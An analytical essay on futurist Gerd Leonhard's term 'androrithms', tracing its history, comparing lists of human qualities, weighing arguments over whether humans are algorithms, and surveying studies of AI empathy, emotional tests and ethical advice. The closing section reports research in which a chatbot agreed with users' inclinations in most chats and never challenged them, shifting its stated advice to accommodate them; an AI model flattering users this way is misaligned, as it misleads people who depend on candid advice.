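# Gerd Leonhard's "androrithms" and the claim that humans are not algorithms

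## What are androrithms, and how did the word spread?

The futurist Gerd Leonhard coined the word "androrithms" for human qualities, such as empathy and creativity, that he contrasts with computer algorithms. He introduced it in his 2016 book *Technology vs. Humanity* and was still promoting it in late 2026. He uses the word to argue that people are not algorithms and to call for protecting these qualities as machines take over more human work.

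Leonhard came to technology through music. Born in Bonn, he studied theology there, moved to the United States in 1982, attended Berklee College of Music and worked as a professional musician before setting up an early internet music business. His first book, *The Future of Music* (2005), written with Dave Kusek, predicted that people would one day subscribe to music as they do to water. Siemens' *The Good Future of AI is Human Augmentation, Not Replacement* (2025), an interview on the engineering company's community website, credits him for this with predicting streaming before Spotify existed. He now lives in Zurich and heads a firm called The Futures Agency. Speaking makes up about 80% of his work, he told Steven Umbrello of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in *Interview with Gerd Leonhard and his New Book TECHNOLOGY vs. HUMANITY* (2016). Catchy new words are useful to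 a speaker, and the 2016 book has others, such as "HellVen", a blend of hell and heaven, for a future that could go either way.

An algorithm, in the dictionary sense, is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem or reaching some end. Long division is an example, since any person or machine that follows the steps in order gets the answer. Many writers use the word far more loosely. In *The Master Algorithm*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos describes Newton's second law as an algorithm. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* rejects that usage. The law (force equals mass times acceleration) relates two continuously varying quantities and has no steps or end point. Leonhard also uses "algorithm" loosely in his posts and talks, where it can mean a procedure, a computer or AI in general, and what "androrithm" excludes changes with the meaning.

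### From "humarithms" to "androrithms"

Leonhard earlier used the word "humarithms" for much the same idea. The earliest dated use found so far is from September 2015, in *Watch these IBM Watson videos* (Leonhard, 2015), which discusses Watson, IBM's question-answering system, and ROSS, a version of Watson for legal work. Leonhard advised readers to use machines as tools for strengthening their own "humarithms", and not to try to beat machines at being smart or efficient. He also disclosed that he had given talks for IBM.

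The word was older than that. A month later, in *Some morsels from my recent keynotes*, Leonhard wrote that he had coined it "a while ago" and that it had stuck with his audiences. He included a slide from a talk in Washington DC that contrasted humarithms with "algorithmic thinking". By July 2016 he was referring to what he had written about humarithms "in the past few years", which would suggest 2014 or earlier, but no text from those years has surfaced. A tagged archive on his blog goes back only to 2015, and it would be weak evidence anyway, since a blogger can tag a post that never uses the word.

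In the October 2015 post, Leonhard was reacting against what he called "machine thinking", the reflex of answering every human need with an app. His examples were the dating service Tinder and Hello Barbie, a doll with a very simple AI that imitated conversation. In this early usage, which predates his long lists of human traits, a humarithm seems to be partly a way of thinking, the alternative to using technology as a shortcut for everything.

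In July 2016, after 18 months of work on his book, Leonhard (2016) announced that Fast Future Publishing, the company of his fellow futurist Rohit Talwar, would publish it on 8 September. The new word appears in a free preview of the book, *Technology vs. Humanity*, from the same month. Leonhard asks there whether data and algorithms will triumph over androrithms, "all that stuff that makes us human". He promises an exact definition later in the book and meanwhile refers readers to his writing on "a similar term, humarithms". The published first chapter, which the executive-search association AESC excerpted in *How can executives and researchers ensure that they’re using social media effectively*, contains the same question and promise but doesn't mention humarithms.

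It is unclear why Leonhard changed "humarithm" to "androrithm", but he used both words in versions of his favourite slogan. In November 2015 he titled a post "Every great algorithm needs a great 'humarithm'", and in September 2016 he wrote that for every amazing algorithm people need to strengthen the androrithm they already have.

Leonhard's fullest short explanation of the term, *What are androrithms*, presents it as a play on words, with human "rhythms" opposed to machine rhythms, meaning algorithms. The pun relies on sound alone, since "algorithm" has nothing to do with rhythm and comes, through medieval Latin, from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century mathematician in Baghdad. Leonhard intends "andro" to mean "human", but the Greek root, *andr-*, strictly means a man as opposed to a woman. The Greek for a human being of either sex is *anthropos*, as in "anthropology". "Android"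 has the same problem, and few people object to it. Nothing in Leonhard's usage suggests that he means men in particular, so the error in the Greek doesn't affect his idea.

### What counts as an androrithm

Leonhard has explained the word in several ways over the years, and the definitions cover different things. In the book's first chapter, androrithms are whatever makes people human. In the September 2016 post, they are "what really matters for most of us", and in an August 2017 caption on his blog, they are what cannot be digitised. Siemens presented them in 2025 as capabilities that machines cannot replicate. Sleep matters to most people and no machine does it, yet it is on none of Leonhard's lists. Mistakes are on the 2016 list, although software makes them too.

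The 2017 caption comes closest to a test for what counts as an androrithm, but it conflicts with the book. If androrithms are the things that nobody *can* digitise, the list gets shorter whenever engineers digitise something new. In the book's preview, though, Leonhard writes that people *should not* try to digitise or automate some things, because those things define them as humans. This warning makes sense only if the attempt might work, or might at least produce a substitute that people accept. By the book's definition, a quality could remain an androrithm even after a machine had learned to imitate it perfectly. Leonhard uses both definitions without choosing between them, and much of the later argument depends on which one he means.

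The lists of androrithms have also changed. The business site The Agility Effect drew one from the book in an undated article. In February 2025, Leonhard's *Androrithms* gave a definition that ChatGPT had written for him. Siemens printed another list that December. In *Gerd Leonhard's Keynote on AI and the Human Future* (Leonhard, 2026), delivered in Barcelona on 17 November 2026, he said which human qualities deserve real investment, but did not use the word "androrithms" in that passage.

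| Date | Source | Qualities named |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Leonhard, blog post | Empathy, compassion, creativity, storytelling; also mystery, serendipity, mistakes, secrets |
| Undated | The Agility Effect, on the book | Emotions, compassion, ethics, happiness, creativity |
| February 2025 | ChatGPT, on Leonhard's blog | Creativity, empathy, ethics, emotional intelligence, intuition, compassion |
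| December 2025 | Siemens, interview | Imagination, intuition, common sense, storytelling, empathy, compassion, creativity, design thinking, negotiation |
| November 2026 | Leonhard, Barcelona talk | Judgment, empathy, courage, imagination |

No quality appears in all five rows. Empathy, creativity and compassion each appear in four, so they form a rough core, but the other qualities vary widely.

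The biggest change between 2016 and 2025 is the loss of the second half of the original list. This half included mystery, serendipity, mistakes and secrets, which Leonhard called "soon to be relicts" that efficient technology would squeeze out of life. He also gave Umbrello a similar list in August 2016, with inefficiencies and unmediated relationships on it, and passages that a reader copied out of *Technology vs. Humanity* add anonymity, hesitation, contemplation and accidents. The December 2025 list has none of these and adds negotiation and design thinking. Much of the 2016 list named things people stand to lose, whereas most of the 2025 list names qualities an employer might advertise for. The audience probably explains some of this, since Siemens was addressing industrial managers and advised them to develop androrithms alongside their technology. The company's writer may also have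 influenced the list, since negotiation and design thinking appear in the article's own summary but not in the words it quotes from Leonhard.

Design thinking is an odd inclusion because it is more like an algorithm than much office work. It is a method for developing products, and instructors commonly teach it as a series of stages, from studying the user to testing a prototype.

The lists mix very different kinds of things. Storytelling and negotiation are skills that people can learn. Compassion is a feeling, or a disposition to have one. Courage and ethical judgement are moral capacities, while intuition and common sense are ways of knowing. Serendipity happens to people when their surroundings leave room for it, so it isn't a personal quality. A secret is information that one person keeps from another. An examiner can compare a machine's negotiating with a person's, but it makes no sense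 to ask whether a machine is better at serendipity. Schools can teach storytelling, but keeping secrets possible is more a matter of privacy law. Any general claim about androrithms, such as that machines will never have them or that they will rise in value, has to hold for all of these, and it seems unlikely that any interesting claim does.

Neither Leonhard's explanations nor the outside accounts give a rule for deciding what counts as an androrithm. Leonhard did not set out to write a theory. He called the book "a spirited manifesto rather than a guidebook", and told Umbrello he had decided not to make it complete and conclusive. An open list may work better for a speaker who wants executives to think about what they value, and its looseness becomes a problem only when an argument depends on the word.

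### Who uses the word

Leonhard has done most of the spreading of the word himself. After the book, he recorded a podcast on its second chapter, "Tech vs Us", in which his content curator, Peter Vander Auwera, interviewed him about androrithms and what makes people human. In March 2019 he published a post, co-produced with Vander Auwera, on programmers' obsession with efficiency, which includes the phrase "what Gerd calls androrithms" (Leonhard, 2019).

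In *Machine Thinking, Reductionism, Androrithms and AI*, from February 2025, Leonhard (2025) shared a podcast and briefing about his work that Google's NotebookLM had generated. He also included ChatGPT's definition of androrithms, remarking that even ChatGPT had something to say on the subject. That definition is looser than his own. Two of its five "key aspects" include the principles that technology should augment people rather than replace them and that AI needs human oversight, which are policies for machines rather than human qualities. ChatGPT's ability to define the term doesn't show that other people have adopted it, since a model can learn it from Leonhard's own pages. After using several AI models to score the book's forecasts in August 2026, Leonhard (2026), in *How well did Gerd Leonhard do with his observations and forecasts*, warned that they often could not tell his predictions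 from those of people he had quoted.

During 2026 the word became something like a brand. "Androrithms, Technology & Humanity" is a topic heading on Leonhard's website, and his video site has an "Androrithms" category. His podcast page, *For the Human Future* (Leonhard, 2026), calls him "Defender of Androrithms". In September, *Some useful Gerd Leonhard Memes as Gifs* (Leonhard, 2026) offered more than twenty images to download and share.

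It is hard to say how many people the word has reached. Leonhard's blog shows 29,646 views for the 2016 explanation and 7,412 for the ChatGPT definition, and the biography at the end of the Siemens interview mentions nearly half a million YouTube subscribers. These figures are promotional, and the view counts don't show who read the pages or took anything from them. People can also subscribe to a channel about the future without ever coming across the word.

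Few others have used the word. Apart from reviews of the book, the known uses come from six outside organisations: Umbrello's institute, AESC, The Agility Effect, Siemens, a Finnish event called The Shift and the European Liberal Forum. Five of them interviewed Leonhard, printed an extract from his book or wrote up one of his talks. Only The Agility Effect wrote about the idea without any evident contribution from him, and it covers the contrast with algorithms in one sentence.

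None of the six develops the concept. The write-up by The Shift repeats that machines have algorithms while humans have androrithms, then concludes that people need to give machines human values and ethics. But Leonhard had told Umbrello in 2016 that machines should not have ethics, even if engineers could provide them. Jazdzewski opens *Tech for Humanity with Gerd Leonhard*, an interview for the European Liberal Forum, by asking how algorithms and androrithms differ. The word "androrithms" does not come up again in the printed conversation, even when he asks Leonhard directly whether human cognition is merely a complex algorithm.

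A few English-language searches of arXiv, PubMed, the news and the wider web found no scholarly uses of the word. They could have missed a German book or an article behind a paywall, but if researchers had taken up the concept in the ten years since Leonhard's book, the searches would normally have found some trace of it.

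## Are humans algorithms, and does Leonhard show that they are not?

"Humans are algorithms" can mean at least three things. It can mean that people decide by working through explicit rules, as a clerk works through a tax form. It can mean that a data profile captures a person, so that a company with enough data about someone knows all there is to know about them. Or it can mean that a computer with enough time and memory could in principle reproduce, step by step, how the brain turns sights and sounds into speech and movement. Leonhard has good arguments against the first two claims, but he doesn't refute the third, which is the one that philosophers and scientists mostly defend.

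### The case that people are algorithms

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known defender of the idea that humans are algorithms. In *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from his book *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) argues that every animal, including *Homo sapiens*, is "an assemblage of organic algorithms" that natural selection has shaped over millions of years. He also argues that a calculation does not depend on what the calculator is made of, since two beads plus two beads equal four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic. He concludes that machines may one day equal or outdo anything an organism can do.

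Harari's abacus example shows that addition doesn't depend on the material that carries it out, but not that everything a brain does is like addition. Some bodily processes clearly aren't, since a computer model of a stomach can get every chemical step right without digesting any food. Harari also recalls that in 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave truck driving as an example of a job that machines could not take over in the foreseeable future, and that Google and Tesla were working on automating it ten years later. This is a good reason to distrust lists of things machines will never do, but it doesn't show that organisms are algorithms. *Are we algorithms*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Harari often blurs the line between speculation and established science.

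Computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, offers a more careful version of the argument. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules, and argued that it could work out anything a person could work out by following fixed steps. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that minds might be understood in terms of such machines. His proposal grew into functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does. Pain, for instance, is whatever state injury typically causes and that leads to distress and attempts to escape. In Mind Matters' *Harari, Humans, Algorithms, and AI* (2026), a Christian theologian who rejects functionalism compares it to calling something a washing machine because it washes. Functionalists can allow for chance in the brain, so the theologian is wrong to add that they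 must think every mental state is predictable.

Computationalism holds that thinking is computation, which is a stronger claim than that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does. Someone could accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger one, just as forecasters compute how a storm will develop without concluding that the storm does arithmetic. No one has demonstrated even the weaker claim for a human brain. The main reason to believe it is that brains are physical objects, and the physical laws known to govern cells seem to allow calculation to any desired accuracy.

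Leonhard has hardly answered Harari in writing. In *Humanity is on 'the highway to digital dictatorship', says Yuval Noah Harari*, Leonhard (2019) shared part of an interview with the historian and added only that he always enjoys "Harari's positive world view", followed by a smiley. Around the same time he made a video clip titled "are organisms just algorithms?", which sounds like a response to Harari. A listing on a video site, *future of humans & machines*, gives the clip's length as 1 minute 43 seconds but has no transcript, so the clip adds nothing to the written record.

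Leonhard came closest to replying in mid-2026, when Jazdzewski asked him whether human cognition is just a complex algorithm. He answered that intelligence and consciousness are not the same. Harari would agree, since his extract is about "highly intelligent non-conscious algorithms" and how they will affect employment. Harari's argument only requires machines to be capable, while Leonhard mostly objects that they don't experience anything, so both could be right.

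Harari and Leonhard do disagree about intuition. Researchers at WU Vienna, who regard Harari's *Homo Deus* as a vehicle for transhumanist ideology, coded 286 passages of the book and found that it treats intuition and emotional intelligence as flawed, whereas Leonhard has presented intuition as an androrithm.

### Bodies, data and logic

Leonhard has never set out his whole case in one place, but his posts and interviews contain four separate arguments.

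Leonhard's oldest argument is about the body. In October 2015 he described a cartoon he had been showing to audiences, which makes the point that people are born, not downloaded. He wrote that people have bodies and so are "not just algorithms". He supported this with a sentence by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which he had found in an essay by Tom Chatfield: "you think with your body, not only with your brain". Kahneman wrote it in "The Associative Machine", a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* about how the words "bananas" and "vomit", side by side, set off memories, feelings and physical reactions that the reader doesn't choose. He was describing an automatic process, which he was content to compare to a machine.

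The argument counts against the picture of people as rule-followers, because nobody consults a rule before feeling sick, and against the picture of people as data profiles, because a browsing history leaves out most of what a body does. But if the body takes part in thinking, that only means there is more to compute. The body is as physical as the brain, and Leonhard gives no reason why its contribution couldn't be computed.

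MAHB's *Yuval Harari*, a reply to Harari on the website of a Stanford-based environmental network, makes the more ambitious biological objection that living organisms cannot be split into hardware and software as a computer can. This is a fair complaint about the metaphor of the mind as a program that happens to run on a brain, but it doesn't show that what an organism does can't be computed. The solar system has no software either, and astronomers calculate its motions very accurately.

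By September 2016 Leonhard had shifted his argument from bodies to data. He wrote that a person who meets him in a hallway needs an average of 1.4 seconds to gain "some kind of basic understanding" of him, even without speaking. But a computer that has taken in his entire browsing and social-network history of the past seven years, an estimated 200 million data points, he wrote, "still does not really understand my values and feelings".

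He gives no source for either figure. Two hundred million data points in seven years come to about 78,000 a day, or nearly one every second. That seems possible only if every small trace counts, such as each movement of a cursor. The 1.4 seconds are easier to believe. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologists Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov asked people to judge traits such as trustworthiness from faces shown for a tenth of a second. Their judgements were much like those of people who had no time limit. But Willis and Todorov didn't test whether the judgements were true, and Leonhard doesn't say how anyone would check that the stranger in the hallway had understood him.

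The comparison is also uneven. The stranger only has to reach a basic understanding, while the computer has to "really understand" Leonhard's values and feelings, which few people passing him in a hallway would manage. The stranger can see his face, his clothes and the way he carries himself, and the computer has none of this information. The 1.4 seconds also don't include the decades the stranger has spent learning to read people. A fair test would give both the same evidence and ask the same questions.

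The example does show that a profile can contain plenty of data and leave out what matters. Someone who reads about cancer every night may be a patient, a nurse or a novelist, and a longer list of the pages they visited may not settle which. But the example can't show that no computation could ever reach the stranger's understanding. The stranger's brain reached it somehow, and if what that brain did is computable, a computer could in principle do the same. Leonhard's word "still" also limits his claim to the machines of 2016.

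The argument about logic is more recent. In the same 2026 interview with Jazdzewski, Leonhard said that people make decisions "based on a hundred things" and not on logic, and that a computer that decided by logic would miss about 90% of what really matters. He didn't explain the percentage, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. The Shift's write-up of one of his talks contains a similar idea, that machines run entirely on "fact and logic" and cannot compute emotions.

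This is probably Leonhard's best argument against the view that people follow explicit rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much fuller version of it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when many AI researchers were trying to write down human expertise as rules. Dreyfus argued that experts rely on know-how that they cannot put into rules, and much of the work on writing such rules did run into trouble.

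As an objection to the claim about computation, the argument confuses how a system's parts work with how the system decides. A computer's circuits carry out logical operations, but it doesn't follow that the computer decides by logic. A program that recommends songs performs billions of exact steps, but it may choose by weighing the time of day, the listener's last ten choices and a random number, without deducing anything. Similarly, neurons fire because of their chemistry, but a person choosing whom to marry isn't thinking about chemistry. Each of Leonhard's hundred things could be one more input to a computation, and Harari holds that emotions are algorithms too. To refute him, Leonhard would have to show that at least one of the hundred things cannot be computed.

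### Do machines experience anything?

Leonhard's remaining argument is about experience. His content curator, Peter Vander Auwera, stated it most clearly in *Machines are Quanta, Humans have Qualia*, a 2019 guest post on Leonhard's blog. He explained that an algorithm can analyse the pixels in an image of an apple, but this analysis doesn't describe what it is like to taste the apple or feel its weight in the hand. Philosophers call these felt qualities of experience "qualia". Vander Auwera calls them "exclusively human", which can't be right, since horses presumably taste apples too. Experience may separate people from machines, but it doesn't separate them from other animals, so it can't be what makes a quality distinctly human.

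Petervan also writes that machines "don't 'exist'", and Leonhard told Jazdzewski the same in 2026, saying that machines can only "copy and simulate existence". Taken literally, this is false, because data centres exist. Leonhard presumably means that machines have no experiences. But saying that they don't exist only restates this, so he still needs a reason to believe it.

The philosopher John Searle offered a reason of this kind in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he replies by following rules for matching characters by their shape. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program handles symbols in the same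 way, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

The main functionalist reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the characters. The system as a whole may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain can understand English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the whole rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds, one of which understands Chinese but can't make itself known to the other. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and which side seems more plausible depends a good deal on whether one already thinks that understanding consists in doing the right things.

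Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't refute the claim about computation. In his thought experiment, the program gives perfect answers, and he accepted that a computer could in principle model the workings of a brain. He denied only that such a model would understand anything. Whether it would feel anything is a further question. The same distinctions affect how people interpret new findings about AI. At the Vatican in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that researchers were finding functional equivalents of human emotions inside advanced AI models (Su, 2026, *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*). A functionalist could take such states as a sign of real emotion if they do enough of what emotions do in people, while someone who agrees with Searle would call them simulation.

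The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio made a stronger version of the body argument in a reply to Harari for HuffPost. Damasio accepts that organisms use algorithms, for example in the genetic machinery that builds them, but denies that they are algorithms. They consist of living cells, each vulnerable, and he argues that this living chemistry is necessary for feelings, which are the basis of moral and aesthetic judgement. If that is right, Harari's abacus is the wrong comparison, and much of what Leonhard calls androrithms depends on being alive.

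Damasio's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He points out that no artificial organism has been shown to have feelings without a living substrate, but this doesn't prove that none could. He also allows that artificial organisms might surpass human intelligence, and thinks it is worth investigating whether they could simulate feelings. If a simulated feeling could guide a machine's judgements as a real one guides a person's, the behaviour would be computable even though the machine felt nothing. Damasio is more convincing when he writes that anyone can stretch the word "algorithm" to cover a system at any level of detail, but that it is unclear what the word then adds. Storms are computable too, so showing that people are computable would not tell us how to treat them.

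### An argument Leonhard does not use

The philosopher J. R. Lucas did attack the claim about computation directly, in a well-known argument he published in 1961. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem covers any consistent set of axioms and rules, *F*, that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, *G(F)*, that is true but can't be proved within *F*. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can still see that *G(F)* is true. Since this works for every *F*, they conclude that no computer program can capture what mathematicians do.

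The standard objection is that the theorem shows only that *G(F)* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that too. To assert *G(F)* outright, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. There is no reason to think that anyone could know this about a set of rules complicated enough to describe a human mathematician, and people do contradict themselves. Penrose offered a revised argument to get around the objection, but most logicians who have examined it remain unconvinced.

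Leonhard doesn't appear to use the argument, and it doesn't fit his position well. Lucas and Penrose place the human advantage in mathematical reasoning, while Leonhard grants that machines are superior in logic and wants people to keep values, ethics and understanding. A proof that brains do something uncomputable also wouldn't show that machines can't reproduce the androrithms. Mind Matters concludes that if humans are not algorithmic, AI will never think as they do. That may be true, but a machine can often get the same result in a different way, as a pocket calculator does with long division.

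### From "cannot" to "should not"

Leonhard does not rule out conscious machines. In the 2026 interview, he asked whether people would eventually have a machine that they could teach to be conscious, and answered, "That is possible, probably". He said that nobody would want one, because "we would be out of control very quickly". Petervan also hedges in the 2019 guest post, writing flatly that machines cannot feel but describing qualia as something only humans can do easily "for the foreseeable future".

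This concession changes Leonhard's argument. If a conscious machine is probably possible, then "machines do not exist" describes only today's machines. He hasn't conceded that people are algorithms, since a conscious machine might work quite differently from a present-day computer, but he can no longer rely on consciousness to separate people from machines permanently. Part of his case becomes a claim about what engineers should not build, which needs different reasons, about control and what makes people's lives go well. He may not mind, since he said in his conversation with Jazdzewski, when it turned to ethics, that what matters is what people should do with technology, not what they can do.

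### "We are a desire, not an algorithm"

In 2026 Leonhard found an unexpected ally in Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about AI. In *We are a desire, not an algorithm*, Leonhard compares his ideas with the Pope's point by point and concludes that they "run completely parallel". His title quotes an address the Pope gave to students and lecturers in Rome on 14 May 2026, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Pastoral Visit of the Holy Father Leo XIV to “La Sapienza” University* (2026).

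At that point in the address, the Pope was talking about anxiety among young people, which he blamed on pressure to perform and on a system that "reduces people to numbers". He brought up AI later, in a passage about war. So he was objecting to measuring people, much as Leonhard does when he complains about efficiency, and the line has little to do with whether a brain could be computed. The Pope came closer to Leonhard's contrast between people and machines in September, when he told UNESCO that AI can correlate data but cannot answer the question of what life means (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*).

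The Pope and Leonhard have different reasons. On the morning of the Rome address, the Pope told people in the university chapel that they were "creatures made in His image", and Su finds the same foundation in the encyclical. The priest Antonio Spadaro (2026) goes further in *Magnifica e ferita*, describing the encyclical as a document about algorithms that culminates in the flesh, by which he means the Christian belief that God became human. Leonhard writes that he is "not religious (or catholic)", although he says in the same post that technology lacks a soul.

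The Pope believes human dignity comes from God, so people would still have it even if a computer could do everything a brain does. Leonhard can't appeal to that belief, so if such a computer ever appeared, he would have to defend the androrithms by explaining why people should want to keep them.

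## Which of the qualities on Leonhard's list can machines now match?

In 2016 Leonhard wrote that a supercomputer could win at chess or Go but "can currently not talk to a 2-year old". In December 2025 he told Siemens that machines were "very bad at imagination" and had no intuition, common sense, storytelling, empathy or compassion. These are largely claims about performance, which researchers can test without settling whether machines feel anything.

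Leonhard draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for computers, and the reverse. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He explained this by evolution. Natural selection has improved animals' seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so they do both without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it slowly.

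In Leonhard's version of Moravec's paradox, whatever is very simple for humans is very hard for machines, and vice versa. This claim covers much more than seeing and moving, and it doesn't fit his own list well. Comforting someone whose father has just died, giving good moral advice and having an original idea aren't simple for most people. Even if the paradox holds, it gives no particular reason to expect machines to be bad at these things.

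The two-year-old would be awkward to use as a test, because toddlers talk mostly about what is in front of them and can't rate the conversation afterwards. In most of the research, adults read text on a screen.

### Empathy

In the usual experiment, a person and a language model each reply to someone's description of a problem, and readers rate both replies without knowing which is which. Readers nearly always rate the model's reply higher. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent reviews. All 19 effect sizes in one favoured AI, as did 13 of the 15 studies in the other. In the paper's first study, writers with a psychology background answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Readers rated these replies 3.71 for empathy on average, compared with 4.14 to 4.20 for replies from three older models.

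The researchers then examined the structure of the replies and found that an AI reply typically restated the problem, told the person that their feelings made sense, and then gave advice or information. A longer version of this template matched 83–90% of the AI replies, while the human replies varied more. About 17% of the hired writers' replies mentioned a similar experience of the writer's own, but none of the AI replies in the first study did. In a second study, 68% of the Reddit comments mentioned one.

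The template isn't noticeable in a single reply, but someone who took their troubles to a chatbot every week might well notice it and like the replies less. One-off ratings can't detect this. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton compares the models' replies to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is closer than most single guesses. He concludes that users are getting "a synthesis of human empathy". That may well explain the models' skill, but it doesn't make their replies less comforting.

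Several earlier studies found that readers rate a reply lower when they learn that an AI wrote it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found little sign of this. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and told readers that a human had written the advice, that an AI had, or nothing about who wrote it. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no statistically significant difference, although the researchers had predicted that it alone would determine how satisfied readers were. The AI's advice averaged 4.02 out of 5 for quality, and the human advice averaged 3.58.

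Readers also judged GPT-4 better than people at detecting the friend's emotional state. The exception was the item closest to what Leonhard means by empathy, which asked whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations". Neither GPT-4 nor the human writers had a significant advantage on it, although GPT-4 has never been through a break-up. But all the writers, including GPT-4, had instructions to sound human, and the researchers picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, so ordinary chatbot replies might do worse.

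People may still want a human reply, even if they rate it lower. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a situation, often a painful one, and then chose between accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI" decks to receive a reply. In the first three studies, they chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, but rated the AI replies higher.

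The size of the AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. In the first study, five undergraduate research assistants wrote them, and the AI led by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, the replies came from trained crisis responders and from people whose writing earlier raters had judged highly empathic, and the lead shrank to about 0.2 points. These results suggest that language models write more comforting messages than the average person who volunteers for a study, but only slightly more comforting ones than people who are good at it.

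### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists also have tests of emotional understanding with right and wrong answers. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with a human average of 56%.

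The human figure comes from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly on students, so the people and the models didn't take them under the same conditions. The questions for at least three of the tests are available online, and the models' training data may have included them. But ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of all five tests, and human test-takers found them about as difficult as the originals. That result is harder to explain by memorised answers.

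The models did much worse on a newer test. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 480 items they wrote in English and Chinese. On recognising hidden emotions in English, no model scored above 38.33%. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models described the colleague as hurt, but the answer key lists "dissatisfied". Some people might agree with the models here, and without a human score on the same questions, it is hard to know how bad 38% is.

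More usefully, the study found that a model can be good at recognising emotions but bad at responding to them. GPT-5 ranked second of the nine on questions with right answers, but in open-ended emotional conversations it ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English, partly because it would briefly acknowledge a feeling and then list solutions. A high score on a test like Schlegel's is therefore weak evidence that a model would support someone well in a crisis.

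### Ethical judgement

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral dilemmas in a *New York Times* column called "The Ethicist". In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer twenty of these dilemmas in Appiah's style, all published after the model's release. The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy, none of whom knew which answers were GPT-4's. They rated his advice and GPT-4's about equally useful. Those who had to choose between the answers picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

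A second experiment, with 642 people, examined trust. When participants saw only the dilemma, they chose a human adviser over an AI 72.6% of the time. When they saw both answers and were told who wrote each, they chose the human's 53.2% of the time, and when they weren't told, 46.3%. Much of the initial resistance seems to come from not having seen what the AI can do.

These results show that readers find a 2023 model's moral advice as useful as a professional's, but not that the advice is right, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check it against. A good explanation also doesn't guarantee good conduct. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models gave sophisticated moral justifications for much less sophisticated choices, and that models reasoned in nearly the same way about six very different dilemmas.

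Ethical judgement arguably also includes the imagination to see a way out of a dilemma that seemed to have only two options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared human proposals with those of three models on 100 cases. Human-written compromises won 29.3% of their head-to-head comparisons overall, and human reframings of the problem won 23.7%. The human reframings did best on feasibility, winning 43%.

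A good adviser sometimes has to disagree, and the evidence that machines can do this is weaker. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a chat. People who talked to the AI found their adviser more rational and trustworthy than people who talked to a human did. But the AI endorsed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Human advisers openly challenged the plan in only 3% of chats, and the AI never did.

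When asked directly how to split the money, the same model gave all £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversations where it named a figure, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model was accommodating the user's point of view. The final donations did not differ significantly between the three groups, so neither the flattery nor the better arguments had a detectable effect here on how much people gave.

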